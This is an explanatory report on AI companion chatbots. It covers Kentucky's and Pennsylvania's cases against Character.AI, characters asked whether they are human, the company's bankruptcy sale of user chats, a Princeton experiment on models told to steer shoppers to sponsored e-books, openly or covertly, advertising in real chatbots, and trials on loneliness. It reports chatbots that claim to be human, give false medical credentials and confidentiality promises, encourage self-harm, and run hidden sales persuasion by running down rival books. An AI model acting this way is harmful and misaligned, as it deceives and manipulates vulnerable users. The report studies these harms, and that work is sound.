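Several complaints about similar characters preceded Emilie. Two consumer groups, the US PIRG Education Fund and the Consumer Federation of America, tested a Character.AI chatbot that posed as a therapist. *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026) quotes the chatbot's assurance that "Anything you share here stays just between you and me." The company discloses that it trains its models on users' interactions, so the chatbot gave a false assurance of confidentiality, which a patient needs to know about before confiding in someone.

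In August 2025, the attorney general of Texas accused Meta and Character.AI of misleading children with mental health claims. The Petrie-Flom Center essay also describes a study that tested several language models and therapy chatbots, including a "Licensed CBT Therapist" (cognitive behavioural therapy) on Character.AI. The researchers reported that the systems stigmatised mental illness, mishandled emergencies and encouraged delusions. The essay does not give separate results for the Character.AI therapist.

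In December 2024, Character.AI announced a stronger disclaimer for characters calling themselves a "psychologist", "therapist" or "doctor". Kentucky Attorney General Russell Coleman objects that the company could have banned the titles instead. The character Emilie was still available as a "Doctor of psychiatry" sixteen months after the announcement.

### Kentucky's case against human-like design

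Kentucky sued Character.AI and its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, in January 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) calls it the first state action against an AI chatbot. Much of the complaint concerns harm to children and their data, but it also alleges that the company deliberately designed its characters so that users would take them for real people.

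Kentucky supports this claim with a line from the company's help page, "Characters are good at pretending to be real". This is awkward evidence, because anyone who reads "pretending" learns that the characters are not real. The state also reproduces App Store reviews from August 2024, taken from an earlier lawsuit. Reviews can show that some users were confused or worried, but not how many. More usefully, the state cites an assessment by Common Sense Media, a group that reviews technology for families. The group warned that characters may contradict the company's disclaimers by claiming to be real.

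None of this proves that anyone at the company intended to fool users. Kentucky's second argument, which depends less on intent, is that the company never told consumers that its characters "would deceptively assure users" that they were real. A parent who sees a notice that the characters are artificial could reasonably assume that the characters will not deny it. If the company knew that they often denied it, it left out something the parent would want to know.

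The suit relies on Kentucky's Consumer Protection Act, which bans unfair, false, misleading or deceptive practices. The state wants a permanent injunction, $2,000 for each wilful violation and the company's gains from the conduct. It also argues in advance against a defence under Section 230, the federal law that generally protects online services from liability for what their users post. Kentucky argues that a character's replies are the company's own content because its model produces them. Emilie's licence number, from the other state's case, illustrates this argument well.

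On 7 October 2026, Kentucky filed an unredacted version of the complaint, but reporters quoted passages on a different subject. *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges* (Horwitz, 2026) describes chats in which characters advised users to harm themselves. These chats matter to the deception claim mainly because Kentucky also accuses the company of advertising the product as safe. The company had received at least one warning, a March 2025 email from a user to its help centre about an abusive character. Oberoi (2026), in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, tried to reproduce the behaviour and could not, though the company had added safeguards by then.

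### How the Garcia case ended

Megan Garcia filed the earlier lawsuit in October 2024. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide after months of chatting with characters based on *Game of Thrones*. She alleged that a manipulative, human-like chatbot had drawn him into a sexual relationship and reinforced his suicidal thoughts. Sewell was paying $9.99 a month for the premium service. He wrote in his journal that he could not go a day without the character, and that both of them became depressed when apart.

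He seems to have believed that the character missed him and suffered, but that entry does not suggest that he thought a person was typing. He had taken a role himself, as a member of the fictional Targaryen family. A notice that the character is an AI may not correct a false belief like his.

Garcia's lawsuit ended without a jury or judge deciding whether Character.AI had deceived Setzer. In May 2025, the judge allowed most of her claims to go forward because she had alleged enough to sue, though she had not yet had to prove them. Character.AI and Google, which she had also sued, settled with her in January 2026, according to a Reuters report relayed by IT之家's *聊天机器人怂恿用户自残、挨饿，Character.AI遭肯塔基州指控“产品存在缺陷* (2026). Jones reports that the court dismissed the case that October.

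### The company's defence

After Pennsylvania sued Character.AI, a company spokesperson declined to discuss the case but told Bloomberg Law that the site's user-created characters "are fictional and intended for entertainment and roleplaying" (*Character.AI Sued by Pennsylvania for Unlawful Medical Practice*, 2026). The company said it had taken "robust steps to make that clear", and pointed to the notices in every chat that remind users that a character is not a real person and that they should not rely on it for any professional advice.

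It has also restricted what minors can do:

- In October 2024, on the day Garcia sued, it announced a revised disclaimer and an alert after an hour on the platform. It also announced changes to the models that minors use, to make sensitive or suggestive content less likely.
- That December, it said it would limit minors to characters that its safety staff had reviewed.
- In March 2025, it began offering parents a summary of how long their children spent with each character.
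- In October 2025, it said it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November and introduce checks on users' ages.

Kentucky answers that children can get around the age checks by entering a false birth date. Even perfect checks would not help an adult who consulted Emilie.

Users write some of the characters, but Kentucky says the company created many of them and adds new ones to follow demand. Its founders also at times described the product as more than entertainment. In January 2023, Shazeer said it would be "super super helpful to people who are lonely or depressed". People who come to the site because they are lonely or depressed are looking for help, even if they get it through a story.

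### When a user knows it is fiction

Much of what happens on Character.AI can reasonably be defended as fiction. When someone opens a chat with Oscar Wilde and the character insists that he is human, the claim is part of the role. The user chose Wilde knowing who he was, and the answer won't change what the user does.

Suppose that Anna and Ben both open a chat with Emilie, whose description says "You are her patient". Anna is playing a melancholy duchess and wants a scene with a clever psychiatrist, so she reads the description as an invitation to play. Ben has barely slept for a month, cannot afford a doctor and has searched the site for "psychiatry", so he reads it as an offer of the help he is looking for. If Emilie gives them both a licence number, Anna can use it as a detail in her story, but it gives Ben a reason to put off seeing a real doctor.

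The notice tells both of them that Emilie is not a real person, which Anna already knew. Ben may skim past it or dismiss it as something companies always print. He may also accept that Emilie is software but assume from its licence number that somebody has approved it to practise. A notice that says only that the character is artificial would not correct that mistake. Character.AI's advice not to rely on characters for professional help addresses it, but Emilie then contradicts that advice. The Petrie-Flom Center essay notes that it is still unclear whether a disclaimer can overcome a contrary claim.

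Software can recognise some differences between Ben's conversation and Anna's, even though it cannot know what either user is thinking. Ben asks about things outside any story, such as his own state's licensing rules and whether he needs medication. An actor playing a doctor would step out of the role if an audience member asked for help with chest pains. Emilie could likewise remain a psychiatrist in Anna's scene but refuse to supply credentials that a user could look up, and Anna would lose very little.

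Pennsylvania's evidence is less clear-cut than Ben's case. Before talking to Emilie, the investigator created a character through the site's prompts, so the company could say that he was role-playing too. But he then described symptoms in ordinary language and asked about the state he lived in. A company that wants to treat this as fiction needs a way to tell such a user from a sincere one, because their messages would look much the same.

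Setzer's case shows a different limit of the fiction defence. He was playing under an invented name in a fantasy world with dragons, and he still became attached to the character in ways that affected his life outside the chats. The defence responds fairly well to a claim that he mistook a chatbot for a woman, but it does not answer the claim that the character exploited his attachment, because that can happen to someone who knows the story is fiction.

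### Asking characters if they are human

In early November 2026, Andelka Phillips, who teaches law at the University of Leicester, put the question to characters on five platforms. Phillips quotes their replies in *The Ticker Tape*.

| Platform and character | Reply | Claimed to be human? |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI, a time traveller | "Yes, I am." | Yes, in role |
| Character.AI, Oscar Wilde | "I am quite human, I assure you" | Yes, in role |
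| Kindroid, a time traveller | "I am, mostly." | Yes, in role |
| Nomi | "I definitely think I'm human." | Yes |
| Nastia, first character | "I'm not quite human" | No |
| Nastia, second character | "fully flesh and blood" | Yes |
| Pi | "I'm not a human" | No |

Five of the seven claimed to be human, but three of those were clearly playing a role. Phillips's question to the Nomi character also appears in print as "I was wondering if we are human?", a wording odd enough to invite a philosophical answer. When she asked whether anyone on the platform was an AI, the character said it was "a Nomi" but could not say whether it was truly an AI.

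The second Nastia character gave the most troubling reply. Phillips had asked a simple question, and nothing in the published exchange suggests that they were acting out a story. The character told her that "to answer straight-up" it was human, then asked what had made her wonder and whether she had been talking to "sketchy characters". The first Nastia character had admitted that it had no body or experiences outside the digital space, so the same platform can produce both answers, perhaps because the characters' personas differ or perhaps by chance.

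These checks covered only one or two characters per platform, so they show that such claims still happened in late 2026, but not how often, and they cannot be used to rank the companies. DarkBench+, a larger test of general models, found that they rarely pose as people, but it did not test companion characters. A model that identifies itself as an AI by default may still claim to be human when instructed to play a human character, such as a 29-year-old nurse from Leeds.

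A better test would give the same model several human personas and ask each of them the question many times, in different wordings. A user who asks "Are you human, wizard?" is playing along with the story, and a false answer does little harm. A user who asks "I need to know before I stop taking my tablets: is this a real doctor?" is asking sincerely, and a false answer could be dangerous. The rate of false answers to sincere questions is the one that matters for consumers. The test would also need to run in the app itself, with its notices and safety filters in place.

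### The bankruptcy and the chats

On 12 October 2026, Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, in which a court supervises a company while it deals with its debts or sells its assets. The company owed more than $50 million. In its announcement, *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), it blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports that the company attributed its failure to high development costs. The lawsuits may have contributed, but they were not the only cause.

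The sale raised the question of who would get the chats. Two days after the filing, the attorneys general of 39 states and the District of Columbia filed a notice in the case. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), they wanted any sale to include privacy and safety protections for users. The company stored users' private conversations about their mental health, relationships and emotional struggles, including some with characters that presented themselves as therapists. The attorneys general also warned that the limits on minors were voluntary, so a buyer could remove them.

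According to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026), the company argued that its privacy policy already allowed it to transfer the data. In early November, its 48-page draft sale contract contained none of the nine conditions that the 40 attorneys general had set, according to Rijo's *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (2026).

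Constantin's *Character.AI 'promised users they would never sell' data, AGs say* (2026) reports that on 14 November the company named an opening bidder for the platform, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which had been formed only a day earlier. On 18 November, the US Trustee, the federal official who oversees bankruptcy cases, appointed an independent privacy expert to advise the court on the sale. The coalition, which had by then grown to 42 attorneys general, objected to the sale. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026) puts the number of US accounts with chat histories at more than 21 million. The attorneys general asked the judge to exclude certain kinds of sensitive data from the sale, along with the models trained on them. They cited cases in which the FTC had made companies destroy models built with improperly obtained data. Jones explains that deleting the chats might not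 be enough, because a model can retain personal details from its training and the company would still have profited from them.

Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid of more than $32 million. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company denied that it was selling data to a data buyer and said the chats would move with the platform so that people could keep their characters and histories. It also promised not to transfer the accounts or data of users under 18. That promise meets part of what the states asked for, but the company can keep it only if it knows which users are minors, and the sale includes the models. The buyer would also receive adults' chats, including any in which a "therapist" promised to keep a secret. The court has scheduled a hearing on the sale for 7 and 8 December.

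## Steering users to sponsored products: the book experiment and advertising in real chatbots

A company can also make money from a trusted character by having it recommend another company's product. Critics said a doll called My Friend Cayla was used this way years before companion characters ran on language models. The doll connected to the internet through a phone app and answered children's questions in a girl's voice. In December 2016, the Norwegian Consumer Council and several American privacy and consumer groups objected that it praised Disney products. It came with stock phrases about Disney films and theme parks, and could name *The Little Mermaid* as its favourite film. The Norwegian council said the app's supplier had a commercial relationship with Disney. The American groups complained to the FTC that nobody told children the remarks were promotional.

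A doll has no favourite film, so the remark was as false as a companion's claim to have had a coffee this morning. Unlike the coffee claim, it could also help sell a product, because a child who hears that her friend loves a film may ask her parents for it. Germany's telecommunications regulator banned the doll in February 2017, though only because it could serve as a hidden listening device.

An investigator could list all of Cayla's phrases because they were fixed, but a language model writes a new recommendation for each user, and a sponsor's influence may be a single sentence in its hidden instructions. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) measured how much such an instruction can change what people choose.

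### A bookshop with hidden sponsors

The three Princeton researchers recruited 2,012 people in the United States who read e-books at least one or two days a week. Each person browsed a catalogue of 5,495 real Kindle titles, priced from $2.99 to $10, and picked one to receive afterwards. The software randomly chose a fifth of the displayed books to be "sponsored". On average, sponsored books were therefore no better or worse than the others, so a shopper unaffected by the promotion would pick one about 20% of the time.

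One group used an ordinary search page, which put two sponsored books at the top of every ten results. The other four groups chatted with an assistant running on one of five models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, or the Chinese models Qwen3 235b and DeepSeek v3.2. Whenever the assistant searched the catalogue, it received five books, one of them sponsored, and showed them in a row that the shopper could swipe through.

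In the first chat group, the sponsored book came first, with its original description. In the second, the researchers told the model to persuade people to choose sponsored books. The third group had the same persuasive model, but participants were warned that the chatbot would promote some products and saw a "Sponsored" label beside those products. In the fourth, the researchers told the model to persuade people without letting them notice.

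| What the shopper used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, sponsored book first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat with persuasion | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chat with persuasion, a warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat with concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Out of 100 shoppers in each group, about 20 would choose a sponsored book by chance. On the search page 22 do, and in the chat that only lists the sponsored book first, 27 do. When the model is told to sell, 61 do, so the sales talk moves about 34 more shoppers to a sponsored book than listing it first does. About 56 still choose one with labels and a warning, and about 41 do with concealed persuasion, which is about twice the number expected by chance.

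The difference between the search page and the chat without persuasion was small enough to be chance. People became much easier to steer only when the chatbot was told to persuade them. Salvi and colleagues found no reliable differences between the five models, so a company could probably have got a similar result from any of them.

### What the shoppers noticed

After choosing a book, participants answered whether they had perceived any bias or steering. Those who had then named the products they thought the system had favoured. In the group with open persuasion and no labels, 22.3% reported bias, and 80.1% of the products they named really were sponsored. The detection score multiplies the two:

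0.223 × 0.801 ≈ 0.179, or 17.9%

People who reported no bias counted as zero, so the score is low mainly because few people noticed any bias. Those who did were usually right about what the model was promoting. But on the search page, only 24.4% of the products people named were sponsored, which is close to the rate expected from guessing.

If 61 of every 100 shoppers chose a sponsored book and only 22 reported bias, at least 39 chose a sponsored book without reporting bias, even if all 22 who reported it also chose one.

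The labelled group's score of 35.1% may be low because the question was about bias, and a shopper might see an openly labelled promotion without thinking of it as bias. The score doesn't mean that nearly two-thirds of people missed the on-screen labels. The researchers similarly suggest that people registered the label without using it to judge the chatbot's advice.

Concealment made the model less persuasive but its bias harder to detect, with only 14.6% of participants in that group reporting bias. The model still raised the share of participants choosing sponsored books well above that in either group without persuasion, so a company worried about complaints might prefer this version to the more effective one.

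### A book or a dollar

People might have clicked on a book to please the chatbot, or to finish the task, without wanting to read it. To test this, the researchers let each participant keep the book or take $1 instead. When they offered $2 in a pilot, almost everyone took the money.

Between 30.3% and 38.7% of each group kept the book, and the differences between groups could have been due to chance. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the models generated "genuine conviction", because people who didn't want their books should have been more likely to swap them for cash.

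The result suggests that steered shoppers valued their books no less than the others did, but the test was undemanding. The average book in the catalogue cost $7.40, and around two-thirds of participants gave theirs up for a dollar. People who care this little about a book are probably easy to steer, and they lose little if the advice is poor. Participants in the chat groups also enjoyed the experience more than those who used the search page, but they were no more confident that their book suited them and no more likely to expect to read it.

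The researchers then explained the experiment, revealed which books were sponsored and let everyone choose again. The share of people keeping the book fell by 1.2 percentage points on the search page, a drop that could be due to chance. It fell by 3.2 points in the chat without persuasion and by about 5 points in each of the three groups with persuasion. In the group with open persuasion and no labels, about 38 people in 100 had first kept their book, so roughly one in eight of them changed their minds.

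Most people stood by their choice, but the information mattered to some of them. It mattered just as much in the labelled group, where the drop was 5.0 points even though everyone had been warned beforehand. Either the labels had left out something people wanted to know, or some people reacted to learning that they had taken part in a study of manipulation. These explanations are hard to separate because the debriefing included both the facts and the unflattering description.

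Participants received the retail price of their e-books instead of the books themselves, because the team ran into practical problems with delivery after collecting the data. This could not have affected anyone's choices, since neither the participants nor the researchers knew about it at the time.

### How the models sold books

The researchers read samples of conversations to classify the models' sales techniques, then used three language models to label all 1,207 chats from the groups with persuasion. They counted a technique only if all three agreed it was present. Six techniques made a book more attractive and five made it less so.

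In the chats with open persuasion, the models almost always praised sponsored books more warmly than the others. Superlatives and emotional language were 96 percentage points more common in descriptions of sponsored books. The models also more often linked these books to the shopper's tastes (by 65 points), made plausible claims about them that could not be confirmed from the catalogue (43 points), and appealed to their popularity (33 points). False claims, such as an invented award, were only 3 points more common.

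The models also described unsponsored books less favorably. Caveats and discouraging remarks were 55 points more common for these books, and flat descriptions that gave no reason to read the book were 42 points more common. On average, the models wrote 67 more words about sponsored books.

If a shopper asks for a slow mystery set somewhere cold, the model might write a paragraph on why the sponsored novel is perfect for someone who loves long winters and quiet detectives. It might describe a rival novel this way: "A crime novel set in Iceland. The pacing may not suit everyone." (Both descriptions are invented.) The second description is fair by itself, though it cautions about pacing to a shopper who asked for a slow book. The model steers the shopper through the difference between the two descriptions, which is hard to see without knowing both novels.

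Discouraging shoppers from unsponsored books seems to have mattered more than praising sponsored ones. Chats were most likely to end with a sponsored choice when the model was especially discouraging or especially brief about unsponsored books. Personalization was the third-strongest predictor. Praise did not predict success, though it was so common that there was little variation to study. These are only associations, because the models chose their own techniques. A shopper with vague tastes, for example, might both invite more sales talk and be easier to persuade.

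When the researchers told the models to hide their intent, the models mostly kept the same techniques but used them less. They personalized less, no longer made their descriptions of unsponsored books so conspicuously short, and cut the extra length of the sponsored descriptions from 67 words to 29.

A ban on false product claims would therefore cover very little of this steering. If a service like this deceived its customers, it would mostly do so by letting them believe its advice was impartial. A label is the obvious way to correct that belief.

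### What the labels did

With the labels and warning, 55.5% of shoppers chose a sponsored book, compared with 61.2% without them, a difference that could be due to chance. The true effect could plausibly be anything from a reduction of about 12 points to an increase of 1 point, based on the published margins of error and ignoring the correction for multiple comparisons. Even the larger reduction would leave nearly half of shoppers choosing a sponsored book, so the experiment is much better evidence that labels don't cancel out a persuasive model's influence than that they have no effect.

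The comparison is also weaker because the researchers tested the unlabelled model in January 2026 and the labelled one in a second study in February, so they did not randomly assign people to see a label. This probably made little difference, since they recruited similar people in the same way. Everyone who saw the label also got the warning, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

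The labels had a small effect partly because the model used nearly the same sales techniques with and without them. Occasionally it even presented sponsorship as a sign of quality. Shoppers can learn from a label that someone paid to promote a book, but not that the chatbot has been playing down the four other books on the screen.

A warning about what the chatbot is doing may work better than a label on the product. Real-time warnings in the *AI Watchdog* experiment made people clearly less likely to follow steered recommendations, though that experiment used different tasks, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Salvi and colleagues also suggest considering measures that don't depend on the shopper, such as keeping recommendations separate from commercial goals, auditing the model's instructions, or limiting the techniques it may use.

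### What a friendship might change

The experiment involved one type of cheap product and a single session with a shopping assistant. Shoppers might resist more when choosing a $900 laptop or a loan, or they might resist less because they know less about loans than about novels. Choosing the sponsored books at random probably made the models' task harder, since a real advertiser could promote a book only to people likely to enjoy it.

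The most important gap in this evidence for companion characters is that participants had no relationship with the assistant. Researchers do not appear to have run a comparable experiment in which the seller is a character the buyer has known for weeks.

A companion may well have a stronger effect, because personalization was among the techniques linked with success and the assistant had only a few messages to work with. A user may have told her companion that her father has just died or that she is trying to get fit, and her replies may have shown which compliments please her. She may also want to please the character, as some Replika users evidently do when they buy presents for theirs.

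There are also reasons to expect the opposite. Participants in the book experiment came to choose a product and wanted recommendations. Someone who has come to talk about her day may find an unprompted pitch for running shoes jarring, particularly from a character that has never mentioned shoes. If she learns that a sponsor paid for the pitch, she may react more strongly than someone who has spent ten minutes with an assistant. In the experiment, only people who had chatted became clearly less willing to keep their books after the debriefing.

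In a direct test, regular users of a companion app would get recommendations either from their own character or from a new one with the same sales instructions. Researchers would have to follow them for some weeks, because repeated contact could either build trust or make people suspicious, as Salvi and colleagues note.

### Who controls the words in real chatbots

Listing a product first and telling the model to sell it produced results 34 points apart, so the most important question about any real advertising system is whether advertisers can influence what the chatbot writes.

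| Product | Where the advertising appears | Can the advertiser affect the chatbot's words? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ChatGPT ads | Under the answer, with a label | Not the answer, according to OpenAI |
| ChatGPT Sponsored Agents | In a separate, labelled chat | Yes |
| Meta AI | Mainly in Facebook and Instagram feeds | No sign of it, though businesses' data can affect replies |
| Sponsored links in Snapchat's My AI | In the chat, with the reply | It can buy a link, with no sign that it writes the reply |
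| Snapchat's AI Sponsored Snaps | In a chat with the brand | Apparently yes |
| HiWaifu | In a video before the chat | No sign of it |

### ChatGPT

OpenAI began testing ads in the United States on 9 February 2026, for adults using the free version of ChatGPT or its cheapest subscription. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) promises that ads "do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you" and that each one is labelled and visually separate from the answer. OpenAI matches ads to the topic of the conversation, past chats and the user's earlier reactions to ads. Advertisers receive totals, such as the number of clicks, but not the chats. The Hans India's *OpenAI Begins Testing Ads on ChatGPT, Promises Answers Will Stay Independent* quotes a similar pledge from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who once called advertising a last resort.

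The ad business grew quickly. By the end of August, ads were generating revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). In October, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reported more than 100,000 advertisers so far and ads in 89 countries.

According to *Ads in ChatGPT*, OpenAI's help page for advertisers, they supply a headline, a short text, an image and a link. They can also give "context hints" describing the conversations in which their product might be relevant, and they bid for each click or view. OpenAI suggests starting with a maximum bid of $3 to $5 per click.

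EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes the next steps. One system turns the conversation into searches for possible ads, and a language model selects candidates. An auction then decides which ad appears and what it costs. A different model writes a neutral introduction to the ad. None of these systems produces the answer. OpenAI can also rewrite an advertiser's headline or translate its text, as MediaPost's *OpenAI Unveils New, Autonomous Ad Enhancements* (2026) reports. AI therefore writes some of the text around an ad, but this text appears below the answer.

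If the system works as described, it resembles the book chat that only changed the order of the products, with a label added, so the 61% figure doesn't apply to it. Outsiders can partly check the promise about answers. Free users can turn ads off if they accept fewer daily messages, so a tester could ask the same shopping questions from many free accounts, with and without ads, and compare the products ChatGPT recommends. This comparison would miss a bias that affects every account, so a second test would look for brands that ChatGPT recommends more often once they start advertising.

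Many people use ChatGPT as a companion, so a user with a free account could see an ad directly under their AI partner's reply. OpenAI keeps ads away from sensitive topics such as health, mental health and politics, and from accounts it believes belong to minors. According to *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the company also tries to keep them out of "emotionally vulnerable" contexts.

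It is unclear whether an ordinary evening chat with an AI boyfriend would count as one. The safeguards also concern where an ad appears. In its February announcement, OpenAI does not say whether a conversation about loneliness can influence the ad beside a later conversation about recipes.

In September, OpenAI began testing Sponsored Agents, a format that gives advertisers much more influence. OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* describes them as chatbots that speak for a business and open when a user clicks on its ad. *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads For Sponsored Agents* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that the chat is labeled and separate from the user's original conversation, and that only selected advertisers in the United States can use the format.

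Shopifreaks' *OpenAI tests a ChatGPT ad format where the click opens a conversation* (2026) describes an earlier version of the format that a user had found in OpenAI's advertising software. OpenAI first built a profile of the business from its website. The advertiser then added its own instructions, a list of products and forms for collecting customers' details. If the current version works the same way, an advertiser can write an instruction very close to the one in the book experiment.

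The closest comparison is the labelled group, in which 55.5% chose a sponsored book. But the book assistant appeared to be advising on the whole catalogue, which made its faint praise for rival books effective, whereas someone who clicks on a shoe company's ad and then chats with the company's agent has good reason to expect a salesperson. The risk is greater if the user forgets that they are no longer talking to the assistant they trust, which might happen because the agent appears in the same app and writes in much the same way.

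### Meta

Meta's system works in the other direction, with conversations influencing the ads, so the chatbot does not need to mention the advertised products. Meta (2025) announced that from 16 December 2025 it would use people's interactions with its generative AI features to choose the posts and ads they see. Digital Watch's *Meta to use AI interactions for content and ad recommendations* gives the example of a user who chats about hiking and may later see posts from hiking groups or ads for boots.

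The practice continued in November 2026. 日本時事新聞's *Meta AIとの会話を広告に使用 総務省WG、大手4社の利用者情報の点検結果まとめる* (2026) reports that a Japanese government working group, in its annual check on four large platforms, found that Meta used adults' conversations with Meta AI for advertising.

Accounts differ on whether users can stop Meta from using their AI chats to personalize ads. Digital Watch says they can opt out through their settings, while The Keyword's *Meta to use AI interactions to personalize ads* says there is no opt-out. Meta says only that people can use its controls to adjust the content and ads they see. Most likely, users can influence which ads appear but can't keep their chats from being used, except by not using the AI.

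It is also not entirely clear which characters the policy covers. The Keyword describes it as applying to users of Meta AI, the company's general assistant. But Open Terms Archive's *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* shows that Facebook's revised policy covers generative AI features across Meta's products, which seems broad enough to include a character like Big sis Billie. Users may confide more in such a character than in an assistant, and someone who sees an ad on Instagram days later may not connect it with the chat.

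The same policy lets Meta personalize ads within its AI features. In June 2026, Meta announced that it would use information from other businesses, such as a user's activity on their websites, to help personalize its chatbot's replies. Gangwar (2026), in *Meta now wants to use your activity from other websites*, reports that users can turn this personalization off, though Meta will still collect the data.

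A shop that sends data about its visitors to Meta could therefore affect what the chatbot later writes to them, without choosing the words or paying for a mention. If a user looked at tents last night and asks for weekend ideas, the chatbot might suggest camping. This may be helpful, and it is very different from instructing the chatbot to sell tents. But users don't know which of their visits the chatbot has taken into account, so it is harder for them to tell an impartial suggestion from a commercial one.

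### Snapchat

Snapchat's My AI comes closer to a companion character speaking for a sponsor. The chatbot describes itself as a virtual friend (Common Sense Media's *My AI*). In 2023, Snapchat's parent company, Snap, began testing sponsored links in My AI's conversations, describing them as a way to connect users with "partners relevant to the conversation in the moment" (ETCentric's *Snap Promotes ‘My AI’ Sponsored Links Tests, New Ad Slots*).

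Microsoft began supplying sponsored links for Snap's My AI chatbot that September. MediaPost's *Microsoft Advertising Powers Sponsored Links In Snap My AI Chatbot* explains that a user who asked where to have dinner might get a link sponsored by a local restaurant or a delivery app. Microsoft Advertising did not show the links to users under 18.

The restaurant apparently bought the link but did not write the text around it. Still, the user asked a friendly character for advice and received an advertisement with the answer. Such placement had a modest effect in the book experiment, but those shoppers had five books to compare. Someone who gets a single restaurant link may have nothing to compare it with unless they search elsewhere.

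Snap has since announced AI Sponsored Snaps, in which users chat with a brand's AI in the same part of the app where they talk to friends. Snap's *The Future of Ads Is Conversational* names the credit-reporting company Experian as the first test partner and quotes an Experian executive saying that people will be able to discuss credit and money "right where they already feel comfortable". Snap reports that its existing sponsored messages produce 22% more conversions (purchases or other actions the advertiser wants), but this is the company's own figure from a sales announcement.

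The brand is the speaker in these chats, so it presumably has a say in what the AI writes. A user who knows they are talking to Experian can take its interests into account. But buying credit has much greater consequences than buying a paperback, and the advertiser has chosen a setting where people are relaxed. Linky's mixed inbox and the position of Billie's chat above Wongbandue's family chats suggest that people judge a message partly by what surrounds it.

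### Companion apps

The clearest case of outside advertising in a companion app is HiWaifu, which shows users a video ad before each chat. The ad doesn't change what the character says. Companion companies mostly use the user's relationship with the character to sell their own subscriptions and virtual goods.

No published case appears to show a companion company selling a character's recommendations to an outside advertiser. This is weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because the book experiment suggests that most users would not notice, and outsiders rarely see a character's instructions. A company would only have to add a line to the character's persona, such as an instruction to mention a brand of tea whenever the user cannot sleep.

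On platforms where users write the characters, a sponsor might not need the company's agreement. A supplement seller could publish a fitness coach whose persona favours their brand, and its recommendations would bypass any advertising system that could label them. The company could find such characters by searching its personas for brand names, but an outsider would have to ask many coaches the same question and look for one that keeps recommending the same product.

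## Trials of companion use: benefits and harms

When a character talks someone into a bad purchase, that person loses money. It is harder to say what someone loses by spending an hour every evening with a companion, since that hour may be the best part of their day. Long use harms people only if it leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been. Comparing users with non-users can't settle this, because lonely people may be more likely to seek out companions. Randomised trials avoid this problem by randomly assigning who uses what, and researchers have now run several, lasting from a day to a month.

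### Relief after a conversation

The most favourable results come from De Freitas, who also led the experiments on goodbyes. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues tested a companion they had built. In one experiment, about 1,100 people recruited online rated their loneliness from 1 to 100 each day for a week. One group talked to the companion daily and the others did not. The team reports in To Vima's *Can AI make us less lonely?* that loneliness fell by an average of 16 points among the companion's users, and that from day to day they were 14 points less lonely than people without it.

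A one-day experiment with about 600 people used more demanding comparisons. According to the design site UX Tigers, loneliness fell by 7 points after a chat with either the AI companion or a person, while watching YouTube made no clear difference. Loneliness fell by 10 points among people who talked to an AI companion that the researchers had passed off as human.

With perhaps 120 people in each group, the difference between 7 and 10 could be due to chance. But the deceived users evidently felt no worse than the others, so we can't learn what is wrong with deceiving someone from a loneliness score taken right after a chat.

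The relief is also short-lived. In the research review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, De Freitas (2026) notes that it recurred with each day's use but did not build up over the week. The relief came mainly from people feeling heard.

UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* describes a two-week trial in which 296 first-semester students texted a randomly chosen fellow student, chatted with a supportive AI "friend" or wrote one sentence in a journal every day. Loneliness fell by around 9% among those who texted a student and by around 2% in each of the other groups, according to The Star's *Lonely?* (2026). De Freitas objects that the paired students had met briefly in person beforehand, and that the chatbot may not have remembered earlier chats.

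The trial's lead author, Ruo-Ning Li, suspects the chatbot did poorly because its users could never give anything back. Some commercial companions imitate this kind of reciprocity by asking users for care, which may make them more satisfying than the trial's chatbot and also harder to leave.

### Users who know it is software and value it

Many users say a companion has helped them, and they understand what it is. *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026) interviewed 16 young adults about their AI romances, and most thought the relationship had been good for them. (The number and ages match the people Chen and Hiniker interviewed about companions that resisted breakups, so the two studies may share participants.) One woman said her companion made her more emotionally stable and better at taking her medication. Another said her companion had helped with her feelings, though she didn't know if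 he had given her the right answer or "just the answer I wanted to hear".

De Freitas's review collects similar evidence from larger groups. Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member, and in one study 3% said the app had helped prevent them from killing themselves. In a six-week study, college students who used a wellness companion had better wellbeing at the end than students who had not received the app. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) mentions a New York pilot in which loneliness declined among nearly 1,000 older adults who used a chatbot.

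Users know best how a conversation made them feel, but they are less reliable about what would have happened without it. Satisfied users are also probably more likely to keep using an app and to answer questions about it. What people give up when they open the app varies too, and is very different for a student surrounded by possible friends than for a widower who seldom leaves his flat. The widower's realistic alternative may be television, so the finding that the companion did better than YouTube is relevant to him.

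### A month of personal chats

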